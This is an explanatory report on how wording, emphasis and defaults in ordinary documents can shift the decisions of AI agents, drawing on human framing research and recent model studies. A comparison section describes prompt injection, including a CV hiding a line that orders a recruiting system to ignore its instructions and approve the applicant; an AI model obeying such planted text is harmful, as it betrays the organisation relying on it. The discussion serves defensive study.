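# How the framing of ordinary documents affects the decisions of AI agents

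## What framing in a document is, and how it reaches an agent

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as looking up records, sending messages, approving payments or installing software. It often works over many steps, with nobody checking each one. Much of the text it works from was written by people for other people, such as support notes, news articles, product pages and records of past decisions. Framing is the way such a text presents facts, through wording, emphasis and tone. Psychologists have long known that framing can shift human choices. The question for agents is whether it also shifts their actions when the text contains no planted instructions and every statement in it is true.

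### One request, step by step

A hypothetical shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The shop's developers have written the agent a standing instruction to refund faulty goods bought within the past year, refuse all other requests, and pass doubtful cases to a person. A customer writes that her kettle has stopped heating and asks for her money back.

The software that runs the agent puts the standing instruction and the customer's message in the model's context, the text the model receives as input. The model responds with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that requests the customer's file. The database returns the order date, the price and a note that a support worker typed after a phone call, and the software adds them to the context. The model then runs again on the longer text. It usually writes out some reasoning first, then either requests another lookup or issues a call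 to pay, refuse or escalate, which the software carries out.

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* similarly defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". It also says that developers used to select documents before the model ran, but many agents now hold only file paths, stored queries or links, and choose what to load as they work. In the refund case, the agent can therefore act on the support worker's note before anyone at the shop has looked at it.

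### One sequence of text

A language model receives instructions, messages and files as a single sequence of tokens, the short chunks of text it processes. *TokenGate* (2026), a paper on processing long prompts more efficiently, writes the input as x = [x_R, x_D], where x_R is the tokens of the request and x_D, which follows, is the tokens of the documents that a user supplied or an agent retrieved. Tool use follows the same pattern. In the training data in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026), the user's instruction, the model's tool call, the tool's result and the final answer are successive segments of text.

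Developers do mark the segments, using role tags. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that these tags divide the stream into system instructions, user messages, the model's own output and tool results. The tags also rank the segments, and tool outputs "should inform but not command". But the tags are themselves tokens in the stream, and they don't always separate a document from the instruction about it. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026) prints one template that puts both inside the user's turn.

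Models can mistake a user's own words for part of a pasted text when nothing marks the boundary. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, built 300 editing tasks in which a user pastes a text and then types a casual remark on the line below. All 20 models they tested sometimes worked the remark into the edited text, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. One model turned "I barely slept last night" into a sentence about a sleepless night inside somebody's technical question. Adding a blank line before the remark did not significantly improve any model's results. Explicit markers around the pasted text lowered the rate for 19 of the 20 models, including from 19.0% to 2.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 32.0% to 11.7% for GPT-5.6-sol. These were chat-style editing tasks with no retrieval, so the rates don't carry over to agents whose tool results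 arrive with tags.

Better markers would reduce that kind of mistake, but they would not eliminate the effects of framing. Even a model that tracked every source perfectly would have to use the support worker's note, because the note is meant to inform the decision, and the model would read the note's wording along with its facts.

### The refund file in two versions

Suppose one version of the note reads "the customer reports a fault" and another reads "the customer claims there is a fault". Both record that the customer told the shop about a fault, and neither settles whether the kettle is broken. They differ in framing, and in particular in tone, which is the attitude the wording conveys. "Reports" is neutral, while "claims" is sceptical. Stance is the side a text takes on the question at issue, here whether to pay. Neither version openly takes a side, but a note that ended "I would refuse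 this one" would, however polite its tone.

Professional readers hear doubt in the word "claims". In *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025) searched 13 million clinical notes from a large US health system for language that undermines a patient's credibility. Their list of terms casting doubt on a patient's sincerity included every form of "claims", along with "insists" and "adamant". They found such terms in 62,480 notes, just under 0.5%.

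Word choice is only one place where framing sits. Liu (2026), in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, a study of news articles, works with three:

- Evaluative wording. The two verbs in the refund note belong here. So do labels, such as the "Inheritance Tax" and "Death Tax" pair in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026).
- Agency, meaning which party the grammar puts in front. "The warehouse sent the customer the wrong kettle" and "the customer received the wrong kettle from the warehouse" describe one event.
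- Prominence. The file might open with the fault, or with the customer's two earlier refunds, and contain the same entries either way.

Communication scholars often use "framing" more broadly. *Visualization and Analysis of Frames in Collections of Messages* (2011) repeats the classic definition, in which to frame is to select some aspects of reality and make them more salient. A writer can therefore frame by leaving things out. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) separates emphasis framing, which stresses some considerations over others, from equivalency framing, which puts logically equivalent information in different words. Its example of equivalency framing is saying either that quitting smoking lengthens life or that continuing to smoke shortens it.

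If the support worker leaves out the customer's photograph of a scorched heating element, the agent has less evidence, and a refusal may be the right decision on the evidence it has. A refusal that results from the worker changing only a verb is harder to justify, because the agent still has the same evidence.

### What separates framing from injection, falsehood and flattery

Other kinds of text can also lead an agent to make bad decisions. We can distinguish most cases by asking who wrote the text, who it was written for, and whether it contains an instruction or a falsehood.

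| | Writer and intended reader | Instruction to the model? | Falsehood? | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | A colleague, for other staff | No | No | The note has "claims" where it could have "reports" |
| Prompt injection | An attacker, for the model | Usually | Possibly | Hidden text in an attachment orders the agent to approve |
| False information | Anyone, for any reader | No | Yes | The file gives the wrong purchase date |
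| Flattery of the user | The user, for the model | Often a request | Possibly | A manager types "this is a scam, right?" and the model agrees |

Prompt injection is text planted to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to ignore its instructions and approve the application. Zhu (2026), in *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation*, studies planted labels that imitate trusted metadata. These labels aren't commands, but Zhu classes them as injection because an attacker wrote them to mislead the model about where they came from.

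An attacker also has to get the planted text in front of the agent. Chang, Bao and colleagues observe in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that ordinary queries rarely retrieve such text unless the attacker has optimised it for retrieval. The support worker's note needs no such optimisation, because the agent looks it up by design. In *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*, Cuadros and Maiga (2026) propose "ambient persuasion" as a provisional name for cases where ordinary content like this precedes an action that nobody authorised. The distinction between an attack and ordinary content is not always clear. For example, a seller who writes honest product copy with shopping agents in mind is writing for the model, but without giving it orders or lying to it.

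Flattery of the user, which researchers call sycophancy, is a response to slant in the user's request rather than in a document. *FramingQA* (2026) rewords questions in law, medicine, finance and robotics so that they lean towards an answer. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) keeps the medical evidence fixed and words the patient's question positively or negatively. A test of document framing instead keeps the request the same and changes the document.

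### Why a filter for planted instructions finds nothing

The usual defences against injection target instructions. Some scan for suspicious phrases, some train the model to rank one source's instructions above another's, and some mark off retrieved text so that the model won't obey it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that gives each instruction a level of authority. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes an early version of the Model Spec, which told models to treat any instruction inside an attachment or tool output as information.

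None of these checks would change "The customer claims there is a fault", because the sentence is already information and contains no order to block or outrank. A fact-checker would also accept it, since the customer did say so.

Liu's results suggest that framing itself is hard to detect. He had a model rewrite 60 news articles, keeping the facts but changing the wording, agency or order to favour or disfavour someone. Three other models then looked for the framing, with a prompt that named all three types. DeepSeek and Qwen identified both the type and the direction of the framing in about 13% of cases, and Kimi in 31%, but Kimi also flagged 75% of the unaltered articles. A filter with error rates like these would be little use on a refund desk. Evaluative wording was the easiest type for all three models to spot, so a word like "claims" may be easier to catch than a rearranged file.

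### Measuring the effect

The framing effect is the difference in how often an agent takes an action under two framings of the same facts:

framing effect = P(action | framing A) − P(action | framing B)

Suppose the refund agent approves the refund in 72 of 100 runs when the note has "reports" and in 58 of 100 when it has "claims". The effect is then 14 percentage points. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models a voting problem in two logically equivalent wordings, 20 times each. One wording stressed the risk to the individual and the other stressed cooperation. The models chose Option B in 4.3% of runs with the first wording and 68.8% with the second, a framing effect of 64.5 percentage points. That framing was in the task itself, where a model has every reason to attend to it, so the figure doesn't show how much one verb in a retrieved file would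 change an agent's decisions.

The formula gives a net figure. If "claims" turned ten approvals into refusals and ten refusals into approvals, the framing effect would be zero even though twenty customers got a different answer.

### Why "the same facts" is the hard condition

The subtraction is easy, but its condition is hard to meet. Liu writes the condition as F(y) = F(x), where x is the original text, y is the reworded one, and F is the set of separate facts in each. Many natural rewordings break it. "A loyal customer reports a fault" adds that the customer has bought before, and "The customer claims there is a fault but sent no photo" adds that evidence is missing, so an agent that responds to either addition is responding to content rather than framing.

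Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, fault earlier studies for mixing framing with persuasion or with changed facts, and built a large benchmark to separate them. Their example shows how hard this is. They reword "a post with harmful ideology" as "a contested idea raising an open debate" and count the underlying facts as the same. A content moderator would surely disagree, because the second phrase leaves out the claim of harm.

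Across three small open models, rewording a scenario to bring out different values changed 36% to 47% of decisions on average, compared with 18% to 22% for plain paraphrase. Making the options more vivid changed 9% to 17%, no more than paraphrase did. The largest effect came from the type of rewording that includes the "contested idea" example, and some of that effect may be a response to altered meaning.

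Even if the two versions a tester compares state the same facts, the writer's choice of words is itself evidence. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, argue that the right standard is information equivalence rather than logical equivalence. Two wordings are information equivalent only when a reader can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the writer's choice between them. Sher and McKenzie give the argument in terms of probability in *Framing effects and rationality*. Let C be a background condition that bears on the decision. If writers are more likely to choose wording A over wording B when C holds than when it doesn't, then a reader who sees A should think C more probable than a reader who sees B should.

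The choice between "claims" and "reports" can carry a lot of information. Suppose one refund request in ten has something wrong with it, and support staff write "claims" in 30% of those cases and 5% of the rest, and "reports" otherwise. Then 40% of the files with "claims" have something wrong with them, against about 8% of the files with "reports", and an agent would be right to look harder at the first group. But if a form fills in the verb automatically, the word carries no information, and an agent that reacts to it is making a mistake.

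The writer's doubt can also be misplaced. Beach and colleagues found that notes about Black patients had 16% higher odds than notes about white patients of containing terms that express doubt about the patient's sincerity, after adjusting for factors including age, insurance, diagnosis and department. They interpreted the difference as bias. If so, the words convey what the clinician believed, but that belief is a poor guide to whether the patient was telling the truth. The refund agent has the same difficulty with "claims". The verb might reflect something the support worker noticed on the phone, a prejudice, or a habit of style, and the agent can't tell which from the note alone.

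## What experiments on people show about framing and defaults

Psychologists usually measure framing effects by giving two groups of people the same facts in different words and comparing their choices. Tests of AI agents use the same design, so the long-running debate about how to interpret its results applies to them too.

### The disease problem

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia answered a short questionnaire in which they imagined that the US was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. They chose between two programmes, assuming that the scientific estimates of each programme's effects were exact. One group read descriptions of the outcomes in terms of lives saved, and the other in terms of deaths.

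| Wording | Sure programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose it | One chance in three of saving all 600, two in three of saving nobody: 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people will die: 22% chose it | One chance in three that nobody dies, two in three that all 600 do: 78% |

Both versions of the problem offer the same sure programme and the same gamble, but support for the sure programme was 50 percentage points lower when the wording counted deaths rather than lives saved. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

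Each student saw only one wording, so nobody can say which of them would have answered differently under the other. But if the two groups were alike to begin with, at least half of the students would have.

Later experiments have mostly supported the effect, though Heilman and Miclea list several that failed to reproduce it and others that found a smaller effect than the original experiment did.

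Part of the effect may also come from the original wording. "200 people will be saved" leaves the reader to work out what happens to the other 400, while the description of the gamble states both of its outcomes. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* reports tests of 81 variants of such problems on samples of 906 and 521 people. The usual pattern can grow, vanish or reverse, depending on whether a description gives the good part of an outcome, the bad part or both. Someone who writes paired documents for an agent can therefore match the numbers and still, by mistake, make one document spell out more than the other.

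### Why prospect theory predicts the reversal

Tversky and Kahneman explained the result with prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. In this theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and the wording can move that point. On this account, readers who see "saved" tend to start from 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain, while those who see "die" tend to start from no deaths and count each death as a loss.

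A gamble that gives outcome x with probability p and outcome y with probability q has the value

V = π(p)·v(x) + π(q)·v(y)

where v is the value function and π turns each probability into a decision weight. The value function is S-shaped. It flattens out as gains grow, so the step from $10 to $20 feels bigger than the step from $110 to $120, and it flattens out in the same way as losses grow.

The flattening is enough to produce the reversal. Take the square root as a simple curve of roughly the right shape, with a minus sign for losses, and use the plain probabilities as weights:

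- Lives saved: the sure programme is worth √200 ≈ 14.1, and the gamble is worth ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2. The sure programme wins.
- Deaths: the sure programme is worth −√400 = −20, and the gamble is worth −⅔ × √600 ≈ −16.3. The gamble wins.

If the curve were a straight line, both comparisons would be ties. Decision weights add to the curve's effect, because people tend to underweight moderate and high probabilities, which makes a possible gain less attractive and a possible loss less frightening.

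The value function is also steeper for losses than for gains, a property called loss aversion. Loss aversion isn't needed to explain the disease problem, though people often cite it as the explanation. A steeper slope multiplies both losses in the "deaths" version by the same factor, so it doesn't change which option people prefer.

Tversky and Kahneman called the theory an approximate and incomplete description, and noted that the S-shaped curve doesn't fit everyone. The theory is also about choices that involve risk, so it makes no direct prediction about a support worker's choice between "claims" and "reports", which involves no gamble.

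### Three types of framing

Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, argued that researchers had been using one name for several different effects. They separated three types:

- Risky choice framing describes the outcomes of a safer and a riskier option as gains or as losses. The disease problem is the standard case.
- Attribute framing describes one property of one thing in positive or negative terms. A pack of minced beef can be "75% lean" or "25% fat", and the experimenter compares how highly people rate it.
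- Goal framing describes either the benefit of doing something or the cost of not doing it. A dentist can say that flossing protects the gums or that skipping it harms them, and the experimenter looks at which message persuades more people.

People judge something different in each of these types of framing, so a large effect in one is weak evidence about another. Heilman and Miclea suggest that some of the field's conflicting results arose because researchers treated framing as a single effect.

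The refund note is closest to attribute framing, but only loosely. "75% lean" and "25% fat" express the same measurement, whereas the word "claims" adds a hint of the writer's attitude.

Expertise offers limited protection against framing effects. *Defaults and Donation Decisions* (Johnson and Goldstein, 2004) describes an experiment in which patients, graduate students and physicians chose between surgery and radiotherapy for lung cancer. Half of each group saw survival rates and half saw the matching death rates. The framing affected the choices of all three groups.

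Most of the early experiments gave each person only one version. Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2002) gave 102 people both versions of all three types of framing, in two sessions a week apart, and calculated a difference for each person. The gap matters because people who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent. A model that starts each run with an empty context has no record of its earlier answer, so a tester can give it both versions without waiting.

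### Defaults and organ donation

A default is the option that takes effect unless someone picks another. Some of the largest effects in this literature come from changing the default, even though doing so can leave the description of every option unchanged.

The most famous example is Johnson and Goldstein's work on organ donation, first published in 2003. They asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state, and to confirm or change their donor status. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate. A third group had to choose with no default, and 79% of them agreed. So the "not a donor" default was the one that moved people away from what most would otherwise have chosen.

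European registers showed a wider gap. The Netherlands had the highest consent rate of four countries where people had to opt in, at 27.5%, while the lowest rate in seven countries where consent was assumed unless people opted out was Sweden's 85.9%. The Dutch government had sent more than 12 million letters asking people to register, in a country of 15.8 million, without changing the rate.

The opt-out consent rate counts everyone who never contacted the registry, including people who had never thought about the question. Donation rates differed much less than consent rates. After adjusting for religion, education and transplant infrastructure, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 donors per million people under opt-out and 14.1 under opt-in. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a later review, describes presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses investment in the health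 services that procure organs.

Defaults also affect decisions about money. One US firm raised its default pension contribution from 0% to 3% of pay, and the share of new employees saving anything rose from 31% to 86%. The same change reduced the number who chose to save more than 3%.

Johnson and Goldstein give three explanations for effects like these, and more than one can apply at once.

**Effort.** Accepting the default takes no work, while changing it may mean filling in a form, finding a stamp or thinking about one's own death. Physical effort can't explain much of the result in the online experiment, where people could change their answer with a single click, but it may help explain why the gap between countries was larger.

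People may take the default as an implied recommendation from whoever set it. A new employee could reasonably assume that the firm chose a 3% default because 3% is a sensible amount to save.

People may treat the default as a reference point, so that leaving it feels like giving something up. Someone who starts as an organ donor would lose the satisfaction of helping others, while someone who starts as a non-donor would lose the comfort of imagining their body intact. If they are loss averse, each puts more weight on what they would give up than on what they would gain.

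Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, found that defaults had larger effects when people could read them as a recommendation or as the status quo. Defaults can also influence people because overriding them takes effort, such as mailing a form. An AI agent doesn't face that kind of effort, though it may need an extra tool call to override a default. If defaults do affect agents, implied recommendation seems the most likely of these three reasons, since models learn from text in which people treat defaults as advice.

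### How large the effects are

Researchers who pool many studies usually report Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons of opt-out with opt-in defaults, covering 73,675 people, and found an average effect of d = 0.68. Where the choice was yes or no, the opt-out default raised uptake by about 27 percentage points. Results varied widely, with 46 comparisons showing a clear positive effect, ten showing no clear effect and two showing a clear negative one. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) contrasts this variation with an earlier description of default effects as "both powerful and law-like".

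Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how options are presented that shifts choices without removing options or materially changing incentives. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled more than 200 studies of all kinds of nudges. The average effect size, after a correction to the paper, was d = 0.43.

That figure set off a dispute about publication bias. If journals prefer positive results, small studies without them stay unpublished, and the average of the published studies is too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data by averaging over several models of this selection. The overall estimate fell from 0.43 to 0.04.

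The breakdown by type of nudge is more useful than the headline result. In the table, a Bayes factor above 1 favours "no average effect", and a value near 1 means the data are inconclusive.

| Type of nudge | Example | d before correction | d after correction | Bayes factor for no average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Information | A letter comparing a household's energy use with its neighbours' | 0.25 | 0.00 | 33.84 |
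| Structure | A default | 0.58 | 0.12 | 1.12 |
| Assistance | A reminder | 0.22 | 0.01 | 9.05 |

Mertens and colleagues put the reframing of information in the "information" group, so that row is the closest to the wording of a document. It also has the strongest evidence against an average effect. But the group includes nutrition labels and energy meters too, so it is only a rough guide to the effect of wording alone. For "structure" nudges, which include defaults, the corrected estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 0 to 0.43.

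Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections to the same data and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They were pessimistic about nudges in general but made an exception for defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues' own test for missing studies offers some support for that exception, since it suggested that, if anything, the literature lacked large effects. Jachimowicz and colleagues advised caution, because such tests are unreliable when results vary so much.

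Some nudges could still work even if the average effect is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) reports that 91% of the estimates in the data are positive. The corrections use models in which true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, many negative results must have gone unpublished. A lopsided spread, in which most nudges do very little and a few do a lot, fits the data equally well.

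Replication Index also calculates that the positive true effects average 0.26 under one of these models and 0.44 under the other. The positive half of any bell curve centred on zero has a positive average, so these figures show that effects vary but are little help in predicting whether a new nudge will work.

Another way to avoid publication bias is to study every trial an organisation has run, whether or not it was published. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained the complete records of two "nudge units", teams that run behavioural trials for US government bodies. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that, in their comparison, nudges raised uptake by an average of 8.7 percentage points in academic journals and 1.4 points in the units' 126 trials, which covered 23 million people. DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the gap to selective publication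 and small samples in the academic work. The 1.4-point increase was still statistically significant. They excluded default changes from their sample, so neither average includes the effect of defaults.

Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) reject such averages altogether. In *Meaningless Means #2*, they argue that the averages mix invalid tests with results that have no common scale. Replication Index gives an example from the nudge data, a cafeteria study in which larger portions led people to eat more, with a d of 3.08. Everyone who finished the main dish got the same score, which reduced the standard deviation and inflated d. For calories in the whole meal, d was about 0.8.

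The size of the effect remains uncertain in the most recent large synthesis. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review article, describes this 2025 analysis by Hu and colleagues, which combined 14 earlier meta-analyses. The average effect size (d) was 0.27. One correction for bias raised it to 0.29, and another reduced it to 0.004.

The figures from experiments on people are a poor predictor of how an agent will behave. But they suggest that defaults are worth testing separately, and that a striking result from one pair of documents may not recur with another.

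### When the choice of words is evidence

Sher and McKenzie argue that the choice of words is itself evidence. If so, some of the responses to framing in these experiments may be sensible, even though the researchers all treated them as unjustified by the facts. In experiments by the psychologists Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson, people were more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it had started out full. Someone who hears "half empty" can therefore guess that the cup was full earlier, even though "half full" describes the same amount of water.

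The wording of a beef label can indicate how the pack compares with others, even though "75% lean" and "25% fat" give the same fat content. Suppose a shopper doesn't know how fatty mince usually is, and thinks this pack is equally likely to be leaner or fattier than most. Suppose also that sellers write "lean" on 90% of the leaner packs and 60% of the fattier ones, and "fat" on the rest. A pack marked "75% lean" then has a 60% chance of being leaner than most, while one marked "25% fat" has a 20% chance, so the shopper is right to prefer the first.

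The inference depends on what the shopper knows. She learns nothing new from the label if she has already compared every pack on the shelf, or if the law requires every seller to state the fat percentage. If all sellers write "lean" because it sells, she can't use the word to tell good packs from bad ones. If shoppers still preferred "75% lean" in any of these cases, the preference would need another explanation. The simplest is that "lean" brings pleasant associations to mind and "fat" unpleasant ones.

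When Levin and Gaeth tested these labels in 1988, people rated the beef more highly if the label said "75% lean", and the difference shrank when they tasted the meat. Both explanations fit this result. Tasting gives people their own evidence, which should make an inference from the label matter less but could also weaken a mere association.

Information leakage fits defaults well, since a default can imply a recommendation and so reveal what the person who set it thinks best. Whether following the default is wise depends on why that person chose it. An employee who saves 3% because the firm seems to advise it has reasoned sensibly, but will save too little if the firm picked 3% to keep its own costs down.

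The argument explains the disease problem less well. An official who says "200 people will be saved" might be hinting at support for the sure programme. But the students had exact figures for both programmes, and a hint from a questionnaire whose author they didn't know seems a weak explanation for a 50-point difference.

Some of Tversky and Kahneman's other results are harder still to defend as good inference. They asked 150 people to make two choices together:

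- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000;
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Most people (73%) chose the sure gain with the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite combination gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. It is $10 better whatever happens, but only 3% chose it. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 other people the two combinations already added up, all 86 chose the better one. People made a similar pattern of mistakes in a version with real money.

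Respondents chose the worse combination because they failed to add up the two choices, and no guess about the experimenter's opinions would justify choosing it. People thus make both reasonable inferences and plain errors when the presentation changes, and a framing effect measured in the usual way can include both. An experimenter can start to separate them by telling readers that a coin toss decided the wording. Readers who believe this have no reason to infer anything from the wording, so any remaining effect is an error.

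## The same figure stated as a gain or as a loss

A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation, or that 10% die. Each figure follows from the other by subtraction. Paired documents built from such figures are the clearest test of framing because they state the same facts, whereas a pair that differs in using "claims" or "reports" may not.

People respond differently to the same figure when it is stated as a gain or as a loss, as they did in the lung cancer experiment. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw only death rates were less inclined to choose surgery than people who saw survival rates or both.

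A surgeon who quotes the death rate instead of the equivalent survival rate may be hinting at doubts. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* rejects the idea that rational people must always treat logically equivalent statements alike.

### Saving 200 people or losing 400

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) uses four scenarios with the structure of the disease problem. In one, an outbreak threatens 600 people. The others put at risk a $600,000 reserve fund, 600 units of city equipment and 600 hectares of forest. The safe option saves a third for certain. The risky option saves everything or nothing, and its chance of success is one in three in two scenarios and somewhere between 10% and 50% in the other two.

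The study used both gain and loss wording for every scenario, so that a difference between topics could not be mistaken for a framing effect. It also included two paraphrases of each original. Each model answered every version 30 times at each of four limits on how much extra information it could read first, with a fresh conversation each time. This produced 11,519 usable choices.

When the models had no extra material to read, all six chose the safe option less often under loss wording than under gain wording. The framing effect ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick, which chose the safe option in 84% of runs under gain wording and 5% under loss wording. People usually shift in the same direction.

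The size of the framing effect depended on the exact wording. Across the original wording and its two paraphrases, the effect varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. Testing only one wording could therefore give a very misleading figure.

### What reading more did

In the other runs, the model first saw the titles of seven information cards, such as "Timing", "Worst case" and "Side effects". It named the cards it wanted to read, up to a limit of two, three or four, and read them before choosing. The table gives the framing effect in percentage points at each limit.

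| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Of the 18 results with cards, 17 were smaller than the same model's result without them. But only two were clearly below 10 points, the threshold Chandramouli and Gernand set before almost all the runs. For Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini, the effect grew again as the limit rose from two cards to four.

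The drop may have causes other than information making models less sensitive to wording. Most of the details on the cards count against the gamble, so a model that switched to the safe option may have been responding to those details. The cards also restate the outcomes in both gain and loss terms. Finally, the prompt changed from a single question with no cards to a two-step exchange with two cards.

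For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the remaining effect came from one text, the outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". Without that text, once the models could read cards, the effect was at most 1 point for GPT-4.1 and at most 3 points for GPT-4o. The models may have recognised a famous textbook problem or reacted to the mention of death. The two wordings are also not perfect complements, which was a problem in the original experiment on people too.

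Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original scenarios and the cards to 198 students. When students opened at most one card before deciding, they chose the safe option 19 percentage points more often in the gain scenarios than in the loss scenarios. When they opened two or more, there was no clear difference.

This resembles the models' results, but it can't show that reading reduces framing effects in people. The students never saw the mirrored versions. They always saw the outbreak and the fund first, framed as gains, and the storm and the wildfire last, framed as losses. They also chose how many cards to open, and they opened fewer as they went on. They opened all four in 54% of the gain decisions but only 34% of the loss decisions. Topic, fatigue and interest could each explain part of the 19 points.

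### Advice on the same odds

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested framing in 240 decisions about health, money, education and careers, and legal matters. These are closer to what people usually ask models about than a choice between a sure thing and a gamble. In one of the 240, the user is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. The questions used success probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

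In this study, a complete group is one model's valid answers to the gain, loss and neutral wordings of one decision at one probability. The recommendation differed between the gain and loss wordings in 2,153 of 6,644 complete groups (32.4%). This is a flip rate, the share of cases in which the decision differs between two versions. It counts changes in both directions, so it is not a net effect.

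| Change from gain to loss wording | Groups | Share of all changes |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain to no | 1,301 | 60% |
| Yes to uncertain | 681 | 32% |
| Other changes into or out of "uncertain" | 129 | 6% |
| Between yes and no, in either direction | 42 | 2% |

Only 0.6% of complete groups showed an outright reversal. The two most common changes both moved the advice away from taking the action. Loss wording more often turned an uncertain answer into a firm "no" than it turned a firm answer into an uncertain one.

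GPT-4o-mini had the highest flip rate, at 63%, while the other six models ranged from 22% to 33%. Loss wording also raised the models' ratings of how risky the action was. On a five-point scale, the increase was largest when the chance of success was 20%, at about half a point, and smallest when it was 80%, at about a tenth of a point.

Some of these changes may be reasonable. Each prompt is written in the first person, and a user who mentions a 40% chance of failure sounds more doubtful than one who mentions a 60% chance of success.

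### Ruling out ordinary variation

A model can also give different answers to the same text, which would produce some flips even if the wording had no effect. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 scenarios in a conversational style and ran three of the models three times on each version. Two runs on the same wording disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons, while a run on the gain wording and one on the loss wording disagreed in 34.3%.

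The first figure is the repeat disagreement, the share of cases in which two runs on the same text give different decisions. The 27-point gap between the figures is good evidence that wording caused most of the flips. These runs used a temperature of zero, the setting that adds the least randomness to a model's output. Repeat disagreement would probably be higher for an agent that runs at a higher temperature.

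A framing effect can look larger than it is when there is no baseline to compare it with. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, eight models answered positively and negatively worded questions about a treatment from the same trial abstracts. The two answers reached the same conclusion in 72.0% of pairs, compared with 76.2% when the two questions were identical, so the wording accounts for about 4 points of the disagreement. The gap was wider in conversations where the user kept pressing the same view over four turns, with 70.7% agreement for opposite wordings and 78.4% for identical ones.

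### Whether reasoning models are exempt

All six models in the card experiment answered without reasoning first. Chandramouli and Gernand left out reasoning models because an earlier study, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), had found them largely insensitive to gain and loss framing. But the gain and loss versions in that study describe different outcomes, not the same outcome in different words. One problem offers a choice between an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a certain win of 3,500, and the "loss" version changes both amounts to losses. Someone who prefers the certain option in both versions is therefore not being inconsistent.

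Zhang and colleagues did hold the facts fixed. In their study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues also tested, changed its recommendation in 33% of groups. Its rate on the conversational prompts was 14%.

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, and found that more reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. Framing shifted the choices of all seven models, but in the opposite direction from that found in people. Although this result is tentative because the test included only five framing problems, it is a reason to measure effects in both directions rather than assume that a model will err the way a person would.

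### Headlines and leading questions

Real documents rarely differ only in whether they give a figure or its exact complement. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, used Chinese news headlines, where tone and numbers tend to change together. They wrote five headlines for each of 60 events, half of them real, and asked four Chinese models to rate the severity of each event on a five-point scale. Compared with a plain headline, an emotional one with an approximate number raised the rating by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and a positive one lowered it by 0.34 to 0.52 points.

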